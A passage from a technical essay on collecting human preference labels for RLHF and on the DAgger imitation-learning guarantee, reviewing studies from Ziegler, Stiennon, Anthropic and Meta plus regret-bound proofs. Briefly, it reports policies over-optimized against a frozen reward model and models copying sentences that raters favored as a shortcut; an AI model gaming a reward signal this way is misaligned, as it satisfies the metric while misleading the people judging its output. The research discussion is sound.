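| Online model, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Online model, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |

(Ziegler and colleagues give the first Reddit figure as 71 percent in their introduction.) With this many texts, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, so raters clearly preferred these online models to these offline ones. It is less certain that another pair of runs would give the same result. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000, although doubling the labels should not make a model worse. If variation between runs can move a result ten points from an even split, an advantage of 14 or 15 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Finding the advantage on both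 datasets strengthens the evidence somewhat. The researchers warn that runs vary considerably and that repeating them with people is expensive.

The last two rows show another problem. The online models had learned to copy whole sentences, which they did 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news. Raters liked this so much that they preferred the opening sentences of the text to the models' summaries, and both to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries mostly truthful. The researchers found 26 of 30 accurate for Reddit posts and 29 of 30 for news, whereas the offline Reddit model often made false statements.

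Raters from the same company supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. The online models' win therefore shows that they fit these raters' choices better, which is the kind of success a regret bound describes. It is weaker evidence that they wrote better summaries.

### From continuous labeling to batches

Continuous labeling was also hard to run. Sampling, labeling and training all depended on one another, so a bug in any part broke the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch to an offline run to find it. By the time they identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that rater's labels. They partly blamed these difficulties for their failure to notice and penalize copying.

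Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed working in batches. A developer would collect labels on the current policy's responses, fit a reward model, train the policy against the fixed reward model, and then collect another batch from the new policy. Slower labeling would leave time to check the raters. The developer could still refit the reward model to all the labels after each batch.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked this way with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They call the arrangement offline, although successive batches included summaries from new policies. The training sets for their reward models grew from about 10,800 comparisons in the first to about 64,700 in the fourth. In the fourth, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had written at least one of the two summaries in only about 23 percent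 of the comparisons. The summaries in the other comparisons came from people, from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, or from picking the highest-scoring of several samples from such a model.

The project does not isolate the effect of fresh comparisons, because Stiennon and colleagues chose which policies to sample without a systematic plan and also improved the training settings and cleaned the data along the way. They repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to check whether the raters changed, and found the preferences roughly constant.

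They also tested how far a policy can be optimized against a frozen reward model. They optimized policies to different degrees against an earlier reward model and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters preferred them less often while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. New labels on the over-optimized summaries might have corrected the reward model, but a stronger KL penalty would also have kept the policy from producing them, and the experiment does not compare the two remedies.

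### Weekly rounds and a matched dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came closer to testing rounds. At Anthropic, crowdworkers talked with 52-billion-parameter models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers updated the models roughly weekly. They collected comparisons of replies from their best policies, mixed these with the old comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

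Their helpfulness data came from three sources:

| Data | Who wrote the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The initial model, with a reward model choosing the best of usually 16 samples | 52,000 |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated weekly | 22,000 |

Raters clearly preferred policies trained on all the data to policies trained without the online part. But the preferred policies also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two policies with the same settings and total amount of data, one using the 44,000 base comparisons and the other using an equal mixture of the three sources, about 15,000 from each. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

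This result shows that the amount of data is not the whole explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of fresh data. One third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, in which the initial model wrote all the replies and a reward model selected better ones. Separating this contribution from that of the online data would require another run without the online data. The raters also changed over time, and Bai and colleagues say that rater quality probably improved. The prompts differed between runs too, because each run drew some of them from its own comparisons.

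Both policies in the test also learned from datasets that were complete before their training began. The online responses in the mixture came from earlier policies in other runs. The comparison therefore supports collecting labels on the responses of improved models, but it doesn't test whether a policy gains further from labels on its own latest responses.

Later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74 percent of held-out base comparisons, 70 percent of those from rejection sampling and 67 percent of the online ones. Bai and colleagues read this as a sign that good replies are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones.

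In a smaller trial, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used two rounds of labeling for agents that people asked to build towers. The first round used 55,000 episodes. For the second, the researchers added labels on the new agent's behavior to the earlier labels, so the second agent had more data as well as fresher data. They left the effect of the amount of data to further research.

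### The Llama rounds

Meta used rounds on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the policy changes, so Meta had raters compare responses from its latest models before each new round of tuning. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model.

Win rates against ChatGPT rose over these versions, but almost everything else changed too. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and the final three batches supplied 45 percent of the total. Meta hired more raters, who became more efficient with practice, and asked them to move from simple prompts to complex ones. It used only rejection sampling through the fourth version, then added PPO. Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the data because it saw no harm from them.

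As the models improved, raters found more pairs nearly equal, and labels on such pairs are hard to learn from. The reward model for helpfulness correctly predicted the rater's choice in 80.7 percent of pairs where the rater called one response significantly better, but in only 54.7 percent of pairs where the rater called it negligibly better or was unsure. Later labels may therefore cover the right responses but give less information about which is better.

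Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second, and the new model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that including the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. A reward model selected these samples, so the result doesn't test pooling human labels, but it does suggest that the newest responses alone can be too narrow a training set.

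For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. Raters compared responses from two different models, recorded how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the winner. Meta fitted the reward model to all the preference data available, as follow-the-leader would, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. It dropped pairs that raters judged close. It also made the prompts harder as the model improved, so the progress from round to round doesn't show the effect of fresh data alone here either.

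Two other findings suggest that fresh samples alone are not enough. Meta tried PPO, which samples from the current policy at every step, and found that DPO on the recent batches performed better and needed less computing power for large models. In early coding experiments, fine-tuning the largest model on its own output did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated code and used the results as feedback, which gave the model information that its own samples lacked.

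*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing such training with open models, credits the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects with showing that iterated collection significantly improves performance. That claim is fair for the procedure as a whole, but only Anthropic's project compared datasets of equal size. The guide also notes that the data, models and training details are not fully accessible, which makes it hard for outsiders to separate the causes of the improvement.

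### Human labels in recent training

Lambert names two main challenges with preference data: it is costly and complex to collect, and it must be collected on responses from the model being trained. Some recent recipes use fresh responses from that model without asking people to label them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a model on prompts from HH-RLHF, the public dataset that grew out of Anthropic's work, without using the dataset's responses or human choices. The current policy generated new responses, and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored them all.

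*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) likewise reports building a reinforcement learning dataset of 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference response, without any human annotators. People still ranked responses used to fine-tune and evaluate the paper's reward models. Neither recipe shows how much human labeling the largest commercial developers still buy.

People also evaluate trained policies, as in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where a majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy to the starting one in 50.7 percent of comparisons and the starting one in 8.7 percent. For a majority of language-model judges, the figures were 63.3 and 13.3 percent. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85 percent of the human verdicts and 83 percent of the automatic ones. The test was small and the annotators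 were not experts, but it is some evidence that such gains do not appear only under automatic judging.

Many members of the public still compare responses on LMArena, a website that ranks language models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses a public release of about 140,000 of these comparisons, spread over 52 models. Restricting them to the five models with the most data leaves only 3,325. A developer could fit a reward model to the LMArena comparisons, but few, if any, of the responses would come from the policy the developer is training.

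None of these uses of human judgment compares fresh responses with fixed ones. A direct test would have the same raters label equal numbers of comparisons on the same prompts in two conditions, one with responses from the starting model and the other with responses from the current model. It would also repeat the training several times. The 2019 comparison using GPT-2 comes closest to this design among the experiments with human labels described above.

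## How dataset aggregation earns its guarantee

The theoretical case for training a policy on its own output comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced dataset aggregation (DAgger) and proved a guarantee for it. In DAgger, the expert names the right action instead of choosing between two responses, so the guarantee does not directly cover preference data. The procedure otherwise resembles the one Christiano and colleagues later used with comparisons. In both, the current policy acts, a labeler judges the result, and the learner refits to all the labels so far.

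### Compounding error

An imitation learner makes H decisions in sequence. At each step it observes a state, such as the image from a car's camera, and takes an action, which influences the next state. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost of an episode is at most H. In behavior cloning, the traditional method, a developer records an expert at work and fits a policy to the recorded pairs of states and actions by ordinary supervised learning. This method ignores the influence of actions on later states.

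*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how this fails when a policy learns to steer a car in a video game. The policy predicts the human driver's steering about as well on held-out images as on training images, so it isn't overfitting. But eventually it steers a little differently from the human, and the car leaves the middle of the road. The human rarely drove away from the middle, so the next image is unlike most of the training data, which makes another error more likely, and the car soon goes off the road.

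Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, giving a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. The lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, contain a short derivation. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, and that one disagreement can spoil every step that follows. A mistake at step h then costs up to H − h, and the expected loss relative to the expert is at most

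$$\varepsilon\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

Ross and colleagues use the simpler bound H²ε. With H = 100 steps and an error rate ε of 1 percent, the sum is 49.5 and the simpler bound is 100, the number of mistakes the learner would make by failing at every step. If errors did not compound, the learner would make one mistake per episode on average.

Real losses can come fairly close to these figures. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the learner's own prediction, so an error carries forward until another error cancels it. At an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

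More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the expert keeps visiting the same states. One solution is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy is trained on the expert's first action. The developer then runs it for one step, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and trains the second policy on the answers. Later policies are trained the same way. Each policy is trained on the states it will encounter, so errors no longer compound. But a task with H steps requires H policies and H rounds of training, which is impractical for something as long as driving.

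### The algorithm

DAgger trains one policy for all steps. In the version below, π_E is the expert, π̂_n is the learner's policy in round n, and q_n is the probability that the expert takes control at each step.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round n, form an acting policy π_n that follows the expert with probability q_n at each step and follows π̂_n otherwise.
3. Run π_n for one or more episodes of H steps.
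4. Ask the expert which action it would take in each state that π_n visited, and record the answers.
5. Add these labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Fit the next policy, π̂_{n+1}, to the whole pool.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best on validation data.

The expert labels every visited state, even when the learner is in control and acts differently. If the learner steers toward the edge of the road, the dataset gains examples of how to steer back. Refitting the policy to the whole dataset in step 6 is follow-the-leader, and it also keeps the policy from forgetting how to handle earlier situations.

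Mixing in the expert is optional. Ross and colleagues usually set q₁ = 1, so the first round collects ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, the learner acts alone after that. Alternatively, the expert's share q_n can shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Early policies make many mistakes that later ones will not, so labels on the resulting states may be of little use. An expert who sometimes takes over can get the learner past those states. The guarantee holds for any schedule in which the average of q_n over the rounds tends to zero.

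### From low regret to a good policy

The proof is easiest to follow without mixing, so that the acting policy and the learner's policy are the same. Let ℓ(s, π) be the loss of policy π for disagreeing with the expert in state s, and let d_{π_n} be the distribution of states that π_n visits. The loss function for round n is

$$\ell_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_n}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The function ℓ_n measures any policy's loss on the states that π_n visited. So ℓ_n(π_n) is the loss of π_n on its own states, which is what matters once the policy acts alone. Behavior cloning instead minimizes a loss on the expert's states.

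Only two steps remain:

$$\min_{n}\,\ell_n(\pi_n)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\pi_n)\;=\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}\;+\;\gamma_N$$

The inequality holds because the smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average. The equality rearranges the definition of regret. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight on the states pooled from all rounds, and γ_N is the learner's average regret. At least one of the N policies therefore has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits, and with a no-regret learner γ_N vanishes as N grows.

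Suppose four rounds produce losses of 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.08, which average 0.14. If the best single policy would have averaged 0.05 on the same states, the average regret is 0.09. The third policy's loss of 0.06 is below the bound of 0.14.

The learner's earlier policies influence which states enter the data, which regret bounds allow but ordinary statistical theory does not. For follow-the-leader, Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the bound

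$$\gamma_N \le \frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

where G is the largest possible gradient of the loss and α is a lower limit on its curvature. It has the same shape as the bound for the guessing game with squared error, and for the same reason.

Mixing adds a correction to the bound because the expert's actions then partly determine which states enter the data. The probability that the expert acts at least once in an episode is at most Hq_n, which limits how far the acting policy's states can differ from the learner's. If the expert's share q_n halves every round, H is 100 and no loss exceeds 1, the theorem's correction is at most about 17/N, which is less than 0.02 after 1,000 rounds.

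The argument so far uses each round's exact loss function. In practice the learner has only a sample of m episodes per round. For losses up to 1, sampling adds at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the error with probability 1 − δ. Reducing this term to 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 60,000 episodes in total. Ross and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to require far fewer, and their experiments succeeded with much less data. Still, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics and related systems, correctly notes that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee good performance from a finite dataset.

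### From disagreements to task cost

A low rate of disagreement with the expert is useful only if disagreements are cheap. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and acts until the end of the episode. Ross and colleagues compare the learner with the expert through a series of hybrids. The hybrid π_{1:h} follows the learner for the first h steps and the expert for the rest, so the series runs from the pure expert at h = 0 to the pure learner at h = H. With J for the expected total cost of an episode,

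$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[J(\pi_{1:h})-J(\pi_{1:h-1})\big]\le uH\varepsilon$$

Two neighboring hybrids differ only in who acts at step h. In both, the learner acts before that step and the expert acts after it, so their costs differ by at most u times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step h. If the loss is at least as large as the probability of disagreement, these probabilities add up to at most Hε over the episode, where ε is now the learner's average loss on its own states.

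Together the two results imply that the best policy in the sequence has a cost at most uH(ε_N + γ_N) above the expert's. With H = 100, u = 1, a loss of 0.01 and negligible regret, this bound is 1, compared with 100 for behavior cloning. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because the 1 percent error rate refers to different states in the two bounds. That rate may be harder to reach on the varied states that learners visit than on the expert's orderly ones.

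The size of u, known as recoverability, depends on the task. If the cost is the number of disagreements, u is at most 1. If the expert needs five steps to get back on course and is then no worse off than before, u is at most 5 and the bound in the example becomes 5. Duisterhof and colleagues contrast walking across a flat field, where missteps are harmless, with walking along a narrow mountain ridge, where the same rate of missteps is disastrous because no expert can undo a fall. When u is as large as H, the bound is again H²ε and DAgger's advantage disappears. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarizes proofs by Rajaraman and colleagues that DAgger has the same bound as behavior cloning in the worst case and can do better when mistakes are recoverable.

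DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014) give the example of learning to drive near a cliff in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert's action is always to go straight, which is easy to imitate, so a learner that only minimizes the number of disagreements may learn to drive off the cliff. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, interrupts the learner at a random step, tries an action and lets the expert finish the episode. It records the total penalty over the rest of the episode, and the next policy learns to choose actions with a low total.

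A problem remains when the learner cannot match the expert. Suppose the expert takes a fast, narrow road along a cliff. No policy in the learner's class can drive it safely, although some could manage a longer, safer road. The recorded costs reflect what would happen if the expert drove the rest of the way, so the narrow road looks better, and the learner takes it and eventually falls off.

### Games, handwriting and software agents

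Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks. One was the racing game Super Tux Kart, played on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A human labeled each image with the correct steering, and a linear policy learned to imitate those labels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images. The policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, and Bagnell puts its failures at three to four per lap. SMILe, an earlier method that keeps a random mixture of policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The human's labels were presumably not perfectly consistent, which makes this a somewhat stronger test than one with a computed expert.

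In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The learner saw only features of recent images and its own recent actions. Mario could travel about 4,200 to 4,300 units per stage. After 20 rounds, DAgger averaged 3,030 units when the expert's share of control halved each round and 2,980 when the learner acted alone after the first round. Behavior cloning did much worse, often because Mario got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching obstacles, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

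The third task was to read handwritten words one character at a time, using the previous prediction as an input. A classifier that ignored the previous character was right 82 percent of the time. Training with the correct previous character raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trains with the learner's own previous prediction, reached 85.5 percent. A modest gain is to be expected, because the previous prediction is only a small part of the input. Each prediction also depends on the image of the current character, so one misread letter seldom ruins the rest of the word.

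Researchers have recently returned to DAgger to train language models that act over many steps. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix bugs in real software, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn, either the small model or the expert acted, and the expert acted less often as training went on. The expert labeled every turn. The table shows the percentage solved of 466 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

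| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger with mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. The results differ from DAgger's by about four points. With 466 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the difference is not large, but it appears for both students.

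Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's on states the student itself had reached. Under behavior cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This supports the explanation more directly than the scores do, because it shows cloning getting worse on the very states its data lack. Mixing mattered most early in training. With 3,000 training samples, DAgger solved 20 of 100 benchmark problems and on-policy distillation solved 13, because a weak student acting alone often ended up in situations where it could learn little.

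### What the proof uses

The argument is short, but it relies on several conditions.

- The expert can label any state that the learner reaches. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out how difficult this is for people, who may have to give rapid steering commands without controlling the car. Some variants reduce the burden by asking for help only in unfamiliar or risky states.
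- The expert follows one rule throughout. If the expert changes between rounds, the pooled labels may contradict one another, and the best policy for the pool need not suit the latest expert.
- The loss is at least as large as the probability of disagreement, and the cost of one disagreement is limited. Otherwise, a low loss does not imply a low task cost.
- The learner has vanishing regret. Follow-the-leader achieves this for losses with enough curvature, but large neural networks do not meet the usual conditions.
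- Some single policy in the class has a low loss on the pooled states. If none does, ε_N is large and so is the bound.
- The developer can keep the best round. A policy that picks one of the N rounds at random before each episode has the same guarantee, because its expected loss is the average over rounds.

Ross and colleagues say that any no-regret learner is sufficient, but Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that for some problems no such learner exists within the original policy class when the loss counts disagreements instead of being smooth. In their construction, with H steps, every available policy leads to states where it is wrong and has an average loss of at least (H − 1)/H, while the best single policy has a loss of at most one half on the pooled states. For H = 100, the regret is therefore at least 0.49 per round, however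 many rounds there are. Choosing a policy at random in each round does not help, because the states still depend on which policy is chosen.

The learner can instead randomize by drawing a new policy from the class at every step of an episode. The loss is then a linear function of the probabilities of drawing each policy, so standard online algorithms achieve vanishing regret. For neural networks, the evidence is mostly practical. Bagnell says that formal results exist only for settings such as linear predictors and kernel methods, but that DAgger works remarkably well elsewhere because many learning algorithms are stable and predict well.

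The guarantee does not assume realizability, so the learner's class need not contain the expert. The best policy in hindsight only has to agree with the expert on most of the pooled states. In the Mario experiment, the expert used information that the learner could not see, so exact imitation was probably impossible. Any such mismatch becomes part of ε_N. If the best policy disagrees with the expert on 20 percent of the pooled states, H is 100 and u is 1, the guarantee still holds, but it allows an extra cost of 20 even after the regret has vanished. As Bagnell puts it, either the pooled problem becomes too hard to fit or one of the policies performs well.

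Interaction may in fact be most valuable when realizability fails. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases, assuming unlimited data:

| Is the expert in the learner's class? | Which states does the expert visit? | What behavior cloning can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Error falls to zero |
| No | Every state the learner visits, at least occasionally | Extra cost of at most CuHε |
| No | Not all the states the learner visits | Extra cost can grow as H²ε |

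Here C is the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit the same state. Only the third case strictly requires an expert to label the learner's states. In the second, Spencer and colleagues showed that a developer with a simulator can reweight the old demonstrations to correct for the difference in state visits. They also found that cloning did very well on common benchmarks, which belong to the first case. The first case is less simple when data is limited, but Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that cloning can often avoid quadratic growth there too.

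### The best round and the last round

The guarantee does not cover the policy from the last round, which developers often deploy because it was trained on the most data. Ross and Bagnell extend the guarantee to that policy only if the distribution of visited states converges, and Cheng and Boots show that it may not converge.

Cheng and Boots's example has two steps, and a policy is a single number x, used as the action at both. The first action leads to the state θx, where θ is a fixed property of the problem. The cost is the squared difference between this state and the second action, or (θ − 1)²x², so the best policy is x = 0. The expert's action always equals the current state, so in round n it recommends θx_n at the second step. They apply AggreVaTe, for which only this second step matters because the expert could still recover from any first action. Follow-the-leader sets the next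 x to the average of all the recommendations so far.

| Round | x when θ = 10 | Cost | x when θ = 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 55 | 245,025 | 0.375 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 220 | 3,920,400 | 0.313 | 0.024 |

With θ = 10, every round makes the policy worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem. After three rounds the pool contains the states 10, 100 and 550, each with itself as the recommended action, and no single number is close to all three. The best loss in hindsight is therefore large, even though the class contains a perfect policy. A perfect policy for the task lowers the bound only if it also agrees with the expert in the states that worse policies reached.

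For general problems, Cheng and Boots define θ as how quickly the gradient of the loss can change when a different policy collects the data, divided by the curvature of the loss. If θ is below 1, each refit moves the policy by less than its average distance from its predecessors, divided by the number of rounds. The policies therefore get closer together, and the last one converges. Over N rounds, its excess loss shrinks in proportion to N^(2(θ−1)). At θ = 0.5, doubling the number of rounds halves the excess, but at θ = 0.9, halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. Cheng and Boots prove that this rate cannot be improved in general and that the sequence can diverge when θ is above 1. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates the positive result as a guarantee that, for θ below 1, the average gap between each round's policy and the best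 policy for that round tends to zero.

Keeping the policy from the best round avoids the need for convergence, but the developer must save every policy and test each one on enough new episodes to tell them apart. With few episodes per policy, the policy that scores best may have done so by chance.

Cheng and Boots also analyze two ways to make the last policy reliable. One is to let the expert permanently control a fixed share of steps. By their formula, a problem with θ = 2 and 100 steps would need the expert to act more than 99 percent of the time, which defeats the purpose of training a learner. The other is to add a penalty that anchors the learner, such as its loss on the expert's demonstrations, with a weight λ greater than θ − 1. This restores convergence and multiplies the remaining error by at most about 1 + λ. For θ = 2, the demonstrations would need slightly more weight than the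 learner's own states.

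## Carrying the guarantee over to comparisons

DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert who can name the right action in any state the learner reaches, but a rater who chooses between two responses doesn't name an action. How much of the guarantee carries over to comparisons depends on what counts as a step (a token, a whole response or a turn of conversation) and on which model is treated as the online learner.

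### Tokens as steps

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) treats text generation as imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is a larger model that the learner copies. A response of 500 tokens is an episode with H = 500. Errors can compound, since one badly chosen token may lead to text unlike anything in the training data. DAgger would address this by querying the expert for the next token at every point in the learner's own response.

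A comparison does not contain that label. When a rater prefers one 500-token response to another, that single choice is the only feedback on about a thousand tokens. The losing response may have been the better one until its 400th token, but DPO still lowers the probability of the whole response, including the good tokens.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, show what kind of comparison could replace DAgger's label. In a given state, their learner can ask an expert to compare two actions. It asks only when the preference models that still fit the earlier answers disagree about the best action. The expert tends to prefer the action that would bring more reward if the expert acted from then on. The method matches the guarantee of AggreVaTe, which needs richer feedback, and the learner can sometimes outperform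 the expert. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive, that the class of preference models contains the true one, and that the models are fitted with a no-regret method. For text, raters would have to compare two possible next tokens by how well an expert could finish the response after each, which is hardly practical for people.

In on-policy distillation, a larger language model supplies DAgger's label directly by giving its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's response (*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2023). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the method as a remedy for the same mismatch that DAgger addresses.

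Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, separate two choices that developers usually make together: whether the teacher or the student writes the text, and the direction of the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. The forward direction averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it trains the student to predict the teacher's next token, as DAgger would. The reverse direction averages over the student's probabilities and works like reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. Student-written text with forward KL is therefore DAgger's closest counterpart, although most on-policy distillation uses reverse KL.

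They trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, using larger Qwen3 models as teachers. Other things equal, training on student-written text gave an average accuracy 1.8 points higher than training on teacher-written text. In the runs with up to 4,096 tokens per response, the advantage was 3.55 points. The remaining runs used only 128 tokens, and if both lengths count equally in the average, their advantage was close to zero. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, because they do more harm in longer episodes.

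Using student-written text also takes more computation, because developers cannot reuse stored responses and teacher probabilities. The direction of the divergence affected later reinforcement learning. After 4,096-token distillation on student-written text, the model trained with reverse KL scored about 45 percent on Math500 but fell to about 36 percent during reinforcement learning, while the DAgger-like version rose from about 40 percent to about 45.

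Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method to continuations of ordinary corpus text, with a frozen teacher scoring the student's 16 most probable tokens at each step. But *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the method scales to very long tasks. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues against plain DAgger for models that use tools, because the teacher also makes mistakes and many actions can be judged right or wrong only later. All these methods copy a teacher, so their success supports DAgger's argument for language models but doesn't extend it to comparisons.

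### Whole responses and conversations as steps

If a step is a whole response, the state is the prompt and H = 1. The sum in the behavior-cloning bound, εH(H − 1)/2, is then zero, because there are no later steps for a mistake to affect. The policy also doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the states are the same with fixed data as with on-policy data. DAgger therefore loses its main advantage, and any benefit of fresh comparisons on single prompts must come from something else.

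Conversations are an exception, because the model's earlier replies become part of the state in later turns. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user and Llama-3-8B as the learner. Its method, REFUEL, picks a turn at random and lets the current model hold the conversation up to that point. The model then finishes the conversation twice. A fixed reward model scores both versions, and the policy learns from the difference in scores, as in REBEL.

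The comparison runs trained only on the last turn. They differed in who wrote the earlier turns and who wrote the replies to be compared. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Earlier turns | Compared replies | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Dataset | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | Dataset | Current model | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
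| DPO | Current model | Current model | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Dataset | 51.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Current model | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Current model | Current model | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | Current model | Current model | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Fresh histories helped most at the fifth turn, where the effect should be largest according to DAgger's argument. REBEL's win rate at that turn rose from 48.4 to 57.8. On average, fresh histories added 2.0 points for DPO and 2.7 for REBEL, while fresh replies added 5.9 and 4.8. Most of the gain for these two algorithms therefore came from fresh replies, which have nothing to do with the distribution of states. For a third algorithm, RLOO, fresh replies lowered the average by 2.1 points and fresh histories raised it by 3.7. With 500 test conversations, each win rate at a single turn has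 a sampling error of about two points, so the small differences are unreliable.

REFUEL's guarantee resembles DAgger's. After N rounds, at least one policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt N} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the average squared error of the fit. C_s and C_y are the largest ratios between how often the comparison policy and the learner's policies reach the same history or write the same reply. The bound grows with H instead of H², but it is useful only for comparison policies whose histories and replies the learner already produces fairly often. Gao and colleagues also take the reward model as given, so the result does not cover learning the reward from people's choices.

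### The reward model as the online learner

For single responses, the no-regret argument carries over if the reward model is the online learner. In each round, a developer fixes the reward model, optimizes a policy against its scores, and samples responses from the policy for a labeler to compare. The reward model's loss is its error in predicting the labels. The developer then refits the reward model to all comparisons so far. The policy determines which examples the reward model is tested on next. In DPO, the policy contains an implicit reward model, so one network serves as both.

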